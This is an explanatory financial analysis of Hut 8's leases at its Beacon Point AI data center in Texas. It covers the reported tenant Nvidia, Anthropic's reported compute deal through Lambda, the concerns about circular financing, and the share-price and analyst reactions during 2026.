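The tenant is probably Nvidia. The Financial Times named it in July 2026, citing five people familiar with the deal. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would use about half the campus through the cloud company Lambda. Neither Hut 8 nor Nvidia seems to have confirmed these reports by early December. If the reports are right, Nvidia has committed to the building for nine years longer than Anthropic, the only reported user.

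### What Hut 8 has confirmed

Hut 8 has disclosed that the tenant had a credit rating of AA− or better in June and signed both Beacon Point leases. The Tech Capital reported in July that Hut 8 said the new tenant was the same "high-investment-grade company" from May.

The rating rules out some candidates, but several large technology companies still fit it. The table uses ratings from late 2025, and heavy borrowing for AI may have changed some of them since.

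| Company | AA− or better? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (Google) | Yes, by at least one notch |
| Nvidia | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, at the lowest qualifying rating |
| Amazon | Yes at S&P, no at Moody's |
| Oracle | No |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and similar AI cloud companies | No; speculative grade or unrated |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | No public rating |

Before the Financial Times report, the Tech Capital guessed that the tenant was a company like Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, because such companies prefer to keep their deals private. Nvidia's DSX design for the building suggests the tenant wants Nvidia chips, but all four of those companies buy them too. Hut 8 said in May that the tenant would train and run AI models at the site. That doesn't quite fit Nvidia, since other companies would apparently do most of that work.

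Hut 8's silence does not help identify the tenant, because Genoot said in May that the company no longer names any tenants. The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre* later argued that a confidentiality clause probably explains the silence, since Hut 8 had every reason to advertise such a strong customer.

### The reports that name Nvidia

The Financial Times reported on 28 July, eight days after Hut 8 announced the Phase 2 lease, that Nvidia was the tenant under both leases. According to the Next Web, Hut 8 did not respond to requests for comment and Nvidia did not confirm the report. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*, 2026).

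Five sources is a lot for a story of this kind, although they may not all have learned of the deal independently. According to *500亿美元得州数据中心神秘租户身份揭晓* (钟, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the story, Nvidia rented the data center because it planned to fill it with its own chips and sublet the capacity to AI cloud companies that it supports.

The Wall Street Journal described a very similar arrangement on 31 August. According to the summary of that report in The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8’s Texas AI Data Center*, Hut 8 leases the building to Nvidia, Lambda installs chips it buys from Nvidia, and Anthropic pays Lambda for the computing. Anthropic agreed to spend $35 billion over six years on about 350 MW of capacity.

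Reuters then confirmed the Anthropic deal's price, supplier and location at Hut 8's Nueces County project through its own source, according to CNA's copy of the Reuters story, *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Verdict adds that the source put the capacity at about 350 MW. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, attributes the six-year term to a source. Anthropic, Lambda, Nvidia and Hut 8 did not immediately comment, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*.

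The 350 MW closely matches one 352 MW phase, but it is unclear from the reports which phase Anthropic will use. The six years should end around 2033 or 2034 if it uses Phase 1, and several months later if it uses Phase 2.

Anthropic would also be a familiar customer. The Energy Mag describes an existing partnership between Hut 8, Anthropic and Fluidstack at River Bend in Louisiana. The Tech Capital says Anthropic signed the River Bend lease, but the tenant there is Fluidstack.

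### Whether Nvidia or Lambda holds the lease

The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) gives Lambda a different role, stating that Lambda holds the lease on the data center and that Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. By this account, Nvidia is not formally a party to the Anthropic deal.

The sourcing for Nvidia is stronger. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* and the Energy Mag both cite the Wall Street Journal as saying that Nvidia itself will hold the lease. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) also names Nvidia as the reported leaseholder. The Financial Times had reached the same conclusion a month earlier. The Next Web gives no separate source for its version and says it has not independently verified the report.

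Hut 8's disclosures also make Lambda an unlikely tenant. In its June filing, Hut 8 described the tenant itself as rated AA− or better. In August, according to w.media, Lambda priced a $926 million "term loan B", a kind of loan that lenders mostly sell to investors in speculative-grade debt. A company with such a high rating would not borrow this way.

The two versions may be partly compatible. If Nvidia leases the building and subleases it to Lambda, both companies hold a lease, but only Nvidia owes rent to Hut 8. The main lease would have to allow subleasing, and Hut 8 has not disclosed whether it does. Nvidia would normally remain liable for the full rent.

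Lambda may also have signed the lease with Hut 8 and had Nvidia guarantee it, as Google does for Fluidstack at River Bend. Nvidia's August disclosures count against this. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $108.5 billion, of which $3.5 billion backs the leases of AI cloud companies. The rent on one phase is $9.8 billion, so Nvidia would be guaranteeing only part of the rent.

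### What later filings add

Nvidia and Anthropic have both published large totals for their commitments since the summer. The totals could include Beacon Point, but they don't confirm it.

Before a major lease begins, the company that signed it normally discloses how much it will owe, often within a total that does not name the landlord. If Nvidia is the tenant, its $19.6 billion of rent at Beacon Point would count as a lease commitment, not a guarantee. The technology news site The Information counted up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments that Nvidia had disclosed as of its July quarter, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Subtracting the $108.5 billion of guarantees leaves $56 billion, which is enough to include the Beacon Point rent but could consist entirely of other deals.

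Nvidia's November figures are larger still, with total commitments to suppliers and customers of $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Beacon Point's rent would be less than 4% of that, so a change in the total is not evidence about any one campus.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company took on about $245 billion of further minimum obligations after 30 June. That sum could include a $35 billion contract from late August and a reported $45 billion deal with Nscale, another cloud company. Anthropic also says in the filing that some of its cloud providers and chip partners have supported its expansion with capital or credit. This is consistent with Nvidia's reported role, but it could equally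 describe Google's guarantees.

### Who pays whom

If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, money passes through four companies before it reaches Hut 8's lenders. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic uses Phase 1, the only phase with a construction bond so far.

| Payer | Recipient | What the payment is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lambda | Computing on about 350 MW | $35 billion over six years |
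| Lambda | Nvidia | Chips | Undisclosed |
| Lambda | Nvidia | Use of the building | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia | Hut 8's project company | Rent | $9.8 billion over 15 years |
| Hut 8's project company | Bondholders | Interest and principal | About $6.9 billion by November 2042 (estimate) |

These amounts overlap, because each company pays its bills partly from what it receives. The Energy Mag warns against adding the $35 billion to Hut 8's rent as if they were one stream of revenue. Some money has also moved in the other direction. Nvidia joined a $480 million funding round for Lambda in February 2025 and, according to Tom's Guide, is an investor in Anthropic.

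Anthropic's payments average about $5.8 billion a year, or roughly $1,400 a month per kilowatt. That is about 11 times Phase 1's starting rent of $125. Rent for the first six years comes to about $3.4 billion, equal to about 10% of what Anthropic pays. The rest has to cover chips, electricity, staff, financing and any profit for Lambda.

This helps explain why Nvidia might rent a building it does not need for itself. If a third of Anthropic's payments were spent on Nvidia chips (a share invented for illustration), Nvidia would receive about $11.7 billion, more than all 15 years of rent on the phase. Much of that would be profit, because Nvidia's margins are high. Nvidia might lose the sale if Lambda had nowhere to install the chips.

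### A six-year customer in a 15-year lease

The contracts have different lengths partly because chips have shorter useful lives than buildings. AI chips lose much of their value within about six years as faster ones appear, and Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, according to Global Data Center Hub. A building and its grid connection can serve several generations of chips. Hut 8's lenders also needed enough committed rent to cover their loans.

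If Anthropic left after six years, Nvidia would still owe rent for years 7 to 15. On the estimated schedule, annual rent would rise from about $629 million in year 7 to about $797 million in year 15, for a nine-year total of about $6.4 billion. Discounted at the bond's 6.129% interest rate, those payments would be worth about $4.7 billion when Anthropic left.

What Nvidia lost would depend on how soon it found another user and at what rent.

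| After year 6, for one phase | Rent that Nvidia could not recover |
|---|---|
| A new user takes over at once and pays the full rent | None |
| The building is empty for a year, then a new user pays the full rent | $0.6 billion |
| The building is empty for a year, then a new user pays half the rent | $3.5 billion |
| The building stays empty until year 15 | $6.4 billion |

Nvidia would also owe property tax, insurance and upkeep while the building was empty, because the lease is triple-net. It could use the halls for its own research or offer to pay Hut 8 to end the lease early, but it could not cancel the lease on its own. A new user might want newer chips that need different power or cooling equipment. Nvidia would probably have to pay for those changes or share their cost, though it might also sell the new chips.

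The six years may not match the lease exactly. Lambda has to install and test its equipment after Hut 8 hands over each hall, and Anthropic may not pay until the computers work. Nvidia could therefore owe several months of rent before Anthropic's first payment, and somewhat less after its last.

Lambda may have agreed to pay Nvidia for longer than six years. The Energy Mag notes that the companies have not disclosed who bears the risk after Anthropic's contract ends. Under a 15-year sublease, Lambda would take the first loss, but Nvidia would be protected only as long as Lambda could pay. Lambda hopes to go public at a valuation of about $12 billion, according to w.media, and 15 years of rent on one phase would equal about four-fifths of that valuation. If Anthropic left and Lambda could not replace it, Nvidia would probably bear much of the cost.

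The exposure is larger for the campus as a whole, because no press report has identified a user for the other phase. Anthropic's contract would cover six years of rent on one phase, about $3.4 billion. The remaining $16.2 billion, or 83% of what the tenant owes at Beacon Point, depends on a renewal or on unnamed customers.

All of this matters much less to Hut 8 if Nvidia signed the leases directly, because the rent would not change when Anthropic left. Hut 8's bondholders have a similar interest in Nvidia's promise, since the project company would still owe them roughly $3.5 billion of the $4.25 billion bond at the end of 2033 on the estimated repayment schedule. Nvidia could easily afford the rent at present. Rent for both phases averages $1.31 billion a year in total, and Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter.

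The risk for Hut 8 is that Nvidia's financial strength depends on demand for AI. A slump deep enough to make Anthropic leave would probably also reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and might force it to pay out on its guarantees elsewhere at the same time. Nvidia's income would have to fall very far before it missed the rent, but the lease runs until about 2042.

### Is Nvidia financing demand for its own chips?

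Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, then helps them borrow or find space. The resulting sales can look like independent demand even though some of the customers could not have bought the chips without Nvidia's help. If those customers fail, Nvidia loses future sales and also has to pay on its commitments.

Nvidia's role in Beacon Point is unusually broad. According to The Next Web's July article, Nvidia designed the template for the building, will supply the chips and now seems to be paying the rent. The Next Web's September article describes a related problem for Anthropic. The company has spread its contracts over many suppliers, but most of them use Nvidia's chips in buildings that Nvidia helped to secure.

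The sums are large enough to worry investors. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for the companies that buy its chips. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as Lambda, that specialise in AI.) The $170 billion consists of the $164.5 billion of commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investments. Fortune reports that Nvidia's involvement has weighed on its share price. In one week of October, according to Parekh, shares in three AI cloud companies fell 15% to 20%, and the bond yield of one of them, CoreWeave, rose above 15%.

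Some critics compare the arrangements to the mortgage lending that led to the 2008 financial crisis, 钟 reports. In both cases, many loans depend on the same assumption, here that demand for computing will keep growing. But the comparison fits Beacon Point only loosely, because a company with a very strong credit rating apparently owes the rent directly and the bond has no lump sum to refinance.

Nvidia's executives say that the demand is real and that there are too few places to put the chips. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive, called demand from AI cloud companies "off the charts". Finance chief Colette Kress described the company's investments in its partners as low-risk for the potential reward, according to Fortune. An executive familiar with the Beacon Point deal similarly argued, according to 钟, that Nvidia used its money to secure the power its chips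 need.

Borrowing costs partly support this argument. Hut 8 borrowed $4.25 billion for Phase 1 at 6.129%. At CoreWeave's 15%, interest on that debt would be about $638 million a year, more than the first year's rent of $527 million. The comparison is extreme because CoreWeave's bonds were under stress and have different security, but it shows why Hut 8 would struggle to finance a building like this on the credit of a company such as Lambda. By signing the lease, Nvidia could get a site built that its customer could not have supported alone.

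Anthropic also has income from outside the circle. Global Data Center Hub reports that it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. The Lambda contract would add about a third to that rate of spending. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can obtain, and that it has underestimated its needs before. It makes these claims in a document meant to sell shares, but the revenue figures support them. But Anthropic's commitments have grown much faster than its revenue. By 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, so it needs years of further growth to pay for what it has ordered.

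Nvidia has a competitive reason to support these customers, too. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, Tunguz (2026) divides Nvidia's $107.6 billion of quarterly data center sales between two groups. The largest cloud companies, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, account for $60.1 billion. AI cloud companies and AI developers, which he says are not designing such chips, account for $47.5 billion. Google, which is promoting its own chips against Nvidia's, uses its credit in a similar way and now guarantees $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, according to the Next Web. If Nvidia did not rent sites like Beacon Point, a competitor might take their electricity supply.

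That motive raises a different concern about control, because a company that holds the lease can influence who uses the building. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* refers to a report that Nvidia told cloud companies they could lease out its chips only to customers it had approved. The Next Web had reported that Nvidia paused a revenue-sharing programme because of internal antitrust concerns, but Nvidia denied pausing what seems to be the same programme. Nobody has reported that customers at Beacon Point need Nvidia's approval.

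The circularity argument is weakest for the capacity Anthropic has reportedly bought, because Anthropic would pay about ten times the rent on the building over six years, and most of its money seems to come from customers and outside investors. The argument is stronger for the nine years after that, and for the other half of the campus, where Nvidia appears to have rented space that no one has yet publicly agreed to use. Nvidia may be growing more cautious, since Tunguz reports that it tightened its financing terms for AI cloud companies in the autumn, but a change of policy would not release it from the two leases in Texas.

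## How the share price and analysts responded

Hut 8's shares rose 35% on 6 May, from about $80.50 to $108.94, adding about $3.2 billion to the company's market value. They kept rising until around early June, then lost the whole gain by the end of August. On 1 December, after Hut 8 announced its 18-year lease, they traded at $63.39, about 21% below their price before the Beacon Point announcement.

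### The size of the jump

Reports of the rise differ mainly because they describe different times of day. Before the market opened, The Energy Mag reported a gain of 30%, and *HUT 8's AI Pivot Is Paying Off Faster Than Expected* (Gill, 2026) reported as much as 36%. After the close, Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 Jumps Most Since 2021 on Texas AI Data Center Lease* (2026) reported 35%. MarketBeat's *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Expected to Rise* gave the exact gain as 35.3% and the previous close as about $80.52.

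The high for 6 May is less certain. One reported figure is $109.88, but on 7 May MarketBeat listed a one-year high of $111.33, which the shares could have reached on 6 May or in early trading on 7 May.

By midday on 7 May the shares had fallen to $101.18, losing about a quarter of the gain. MarketBeat's *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Price Target Raised to $130.00* attributed the fall to traders taking profits.

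### First-quarter results on the same morning

Hut 8 (2026) also published its first-quarter results on 6 May, so the share price rise was a response to two sets of news. Revenue was $71.0 million, up from $21.8 million a year earlier, but the company made a net loss of $253.1 million. This was mainly due to a $295.7 million loss on digital assets, most of it from a fall in the value of bitcoin it still held. Without that item, Hut 8 would still have had an operating loss of about $75 million.

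Analysts had expected an adjusted loss of $0.28 a share and revenue of $77.7 million, according to Moadel's *Canaccord Just Nearly Doubled Hut 8 Price Target to $130*. The adjusted loss was only $0.12 a share, but revenue was about 9% below the forecast. Such mixed results would not normally lift a share price by a third, so the lease probably explains most of the jump.

The shares had also been rising quickly before the announcement. Barchart's *HUT Stock Alert* put the gain since the start of April at nearly 150%. If that figure includes the jump on 6 May, the price was about $44 at the start of April and had risen by more than 80% before Hut 8 announced the lease. Some buyers may have expected a deal at Beacon Point, in which case the one-day rise understates what they thought the deal was worth.

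The jump in the share price is weak evidence about the quality of the lease, because most people trading that day had only the announcement and the earnings call, and did not know who the tenant was.

### Why a $9.8 billion lease added $3.2 billion

Hut 8 had about 112.5 million shares at the time, so the $28.42 rise in its share price increased its market value by about $3.2 billion, from $9.1 billion to $12.3 billion. The gain was closer to $3.5 billion if the share count includes the 9.7 million shares that Coatue received when it converted its loan later in May.

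The gain was far below $9.8 billion because shareholders get only the rent left after construction costs and debt, and they bear the risk of delays. The discounted value of the base-term rent was roughly $4 billion to $5.6 billion at signing, and the building will probably cost more than $4 billion.

$3.2 billion looks high for Phase 1's base term alone, since the bond payments would leave only about $2.9 billion of undiscounted rent. Investors did not know the bond's terms in May, but they could estimate them well from River Bend's bond. They were probably also paying for possible renewals, the unleased half of the campus, and the chance of more leases like this one.

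### What analysts said in May

Several firms raised their price targets for Hut 8 within two days of the announcement. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year's time.

| Firm | Old target | New target | New target compared with the 6 May close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens JMP | $100 | $140 | +29% |
| Canaccord | $70 | $130 | +19% |
| Needham | $88 | $128 | +17% |
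| Piper Sandler | $93 | $127 | +17% |
| BTIG | $90 | $115 | +6% |

Needham, Canaccord and BTIG rated the shares "buy", and Piper Sandler gave them a similar rating, "overweight". All five old targets were below the new share price, so these analysts had to raise their targets or explain why they still recommended the shares. Canaccord's old $70 target was already out of date before the announcement, which makes its 86% increase look larger than it really was.

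According to Moadel, Canaccord said Hut 8's two AI leases had "some of the best terms we have seen across the sector." Needham's reasoning was clearer in July, when it raised its price target again, to $145, after the Phase 2 lease. TIKR's *Hut 8 Stock Pops 10%* reports that Needham pointed to net operating income of about $1.86 million a year per megawatt. That figure is $655 million divided by 352 MW, so the argument applies equally to Phase 1.

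Moadel also lists Arete Research's $136 target among the responses to the lease, but MarketBeat dates it to 23 March, more than six weeks before the lease. Weiss Ratings, which had cut the shares to "sell" in March, was the only clear dissenter in May.

### How NOI becomes a price target

Analysts often value a planned building by multiplying its expected annual NOI by a multiple based on the prices of similar buildings. They then subtract the debt, discount the result for the time until the building is finished, and divide by the number of shares to get a value per share. A higher multiple implies that investors see the income as safer or expect it to grow faster.

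The following example for Phase 1 uses invented multiples, $4.25 billion of debt, a 10% annual discount rate over two years, and the 123.2 million shares outstanding at the end of June.

| Step | Multiple of 12 | Multiple of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average NOI of $655 million × multiple | $7.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| After subtracting debt | $3.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Discounted for two years | $3.0 billion | $4.6 billion |
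| Value per share | $24 | $37 |

Raising the multiple by a quarter raises the value per share by more than half, because the debt stays the same. The choice of NOI matters just as much. The multiple of 12 gives only about $14 a share when applied to the estimated first-year rent of $527 million instead of the 15-year average. Analysts who agree on every lease term can therefore arrive at very different price targets.

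Benchmark's analyst, Mark Palmer, added up separate values for each part of the company. He raised his target from $85 to $165 on 14 July, according to The Block's *Benchmark sees ‘long pathway for growth’ in Hut 8* (2026). His valuation included both AI leases, Hut 8's bitcoin, and its 60% stake in American Bitcoin. He said that switching Beacon Point to AI "changes the math" for the company. Eight days later he went to $195 because of the Phase 2 lease, The Block's *Benchmark sees Hut 8 becoming a 'power-first data center REIT'* (2026) reported. (A REIT is a company that owns property and pays most of its income to shareholders.)

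The bitcoin was worth nearly $680 million at the time, or less than $6 a share. Applying the example's method to River Bend and both phases of Beacon Point, assuming similar debt on Phase 2, gives about $63 a share at a multiple of 12 and $99 at 15. On these assumptions, a target of $195 needs a much higher multiple or a lot of value from projects that did not yet have tenants.

### From the July lease to December

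The table compares later prices with the estimated close of $80.52 on 5 May.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price | Change from 5 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Phase 1 lease | $108.94 | +35% |
| About early June | One-year high | $140.80 | +75% |
| 14 July | Six days before the Phase 2 lease | About $97 | +20% |
| 22 July | Two days after the Phase 2 lease | About $111 | +38% |
| 31 August | Report that Anthropic would use the site | $78.59 | −2% |
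| 7 October | Before the October sell-off | $89.30 | +11% |
| 5 November | Day after third-quarter results | $45.95 | −43% |
| 1 December | 18-year lease | $63.39 | −21% |

The date of the high is an estimate. The Block reported on 14 July that the shares had fallen almost 30% in six weeks, which implies a price near $138 at the start of June.

According to TIKR, AI infrastructure shares were falling before the Phase 2 lease because Chinese companies had released AI models that needed less computing power and Meta was reportedly considering leasing out some of its own capacity. Both developments raised the possibility that developers were building too many data centers.

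The Phase 2 announcement lifted Hut 8's shares by 10% according to TIKR, or 14% according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease*. Both figures are much smaller than May's rise, although the rent was the same. Investors may have expected the existing tenant to lease the rest of the campus, since Hut 8 had disclosed the tenant's right of first offer. TIKR also reports that IREN rose 15% and Cipher 11%, so the lease seems to have either helped other companies' shares or coincided with a wider recovery.

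Hut 8's shares closed at $88.65 on 20 August and fell to about $81 the next day, according to Griffin (2026), in *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Down 8.8%*. By then, Hut 8 had reported second-quarter revenue and earnings below forecasts, and Governor Abbott had ordered his review of data centers. Either could have contributed to the fall, but TeraWulf and IREN also fell on 21 August, though by less. On 31 August, Hut 8 closed at $78.59, slightly below its price before the May announcement, even though the Financial Times had by then named Nvidia as the tenant.

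### Why the shares fell in the autumn

Hut 8's shares began falling with the wider market on 8 October, when they lost 7.5%, according to Edgeman (2026) in *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Down 7.5%*. Bond yields and oil prices were rising sharply that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hut 8 (HUT) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. Higher yields make Hut 8's future rent worth less today and Phase 2 more expensive to finance. The shares fell about another 10% in mid-October, during what International Business Times' *Hut 8 Shares Fall 10 Percent* (2026) described as broader weakness in bitcoin and AI infrastructure shares.

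Hut 8's third-quarter results on 4 November disappointed investors. Revenue was $71.1 million, below the $77 million analysts expected (Daodu, 2026, *Hut 8 Sold 3,102 Bitcoin to Buy Back $250 Million*). The shares closed at $48.94, down 23% on the day. They had risen 16% the day before, so they fell about 11% over the two days.

The $6 million revenue shortfall was small compared with the $1.75 billion a year that Hut 8 expected from its AI leases. The company also disclosed that it had sold bitcoin to buy back 3.3 million shares for $250 million. It paid about $75 a share, roughly 50% more than that day's closing price. Glennan argued that the share price did not reflect the company's contracted revenue and power capacity.

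Hut 8's shares fell 56% between 22 July and 4 November. The documented reasons concern interest rates, possible oversupply and Hut 8's existing business more than the terms of the Beacon Point leases. Bitcoin's price does not explain the fall, since it rose from about $66,000 to about $80,000 over the same period. Hut 8 had not announced a delay at Beacon Point either. It still planned to bring power to the site in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Shares Gap Up* (Jones, 2026).

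### Lower targets, but still "buy"

Most analysts cut their price targets in November but kept their recommendations. Needham lowered its target from $138 to $101, Wells Fargo from $175 to $148 and Cantor Fitzgerald from $151 to $127 (Kearing, 2026, *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Gets Price Target Reduction from Wells Fargo*). Morgan Stanley made a larger cut, from $275 to $184 (Wilder, 2026, *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Gets Price Target Reduction from Morgan Stanley*). All four kept a "buy" or "overweight" rating.

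Analysts' average price target was still $141.59 on 6 November, about three times the previous day's close. In May the average had been below the share price, because many analysts had not yet raised their targets to reflect the rise. Since the targets lagged the price both when it rose and when it fell, they are weak independent evidence of what the lease is worth.

Of the 24 analysts in Jones's count, 22 rated Hut 8's shares "buy" or better. Rothschild & Co Redburn was more cautious, starting coverage on 21 September with a "neutral" rating and a price target of $96. Weiss Ratings still rated the shares "sell".

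The share price partly recovered after the December lease. The shares were up nearly 10% before the market opened, according to Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026), and later rose 12% to $63.39, according to CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026). On roughly 120 million shares, the 12% rise added about $0.8 billion of market value, or 11% of the lease's $7.2 billion base-term value, compared with 33% in May. Hut 8 also agreed that day to pay American Bitcoin up to $460 million, which may have limited the gain.
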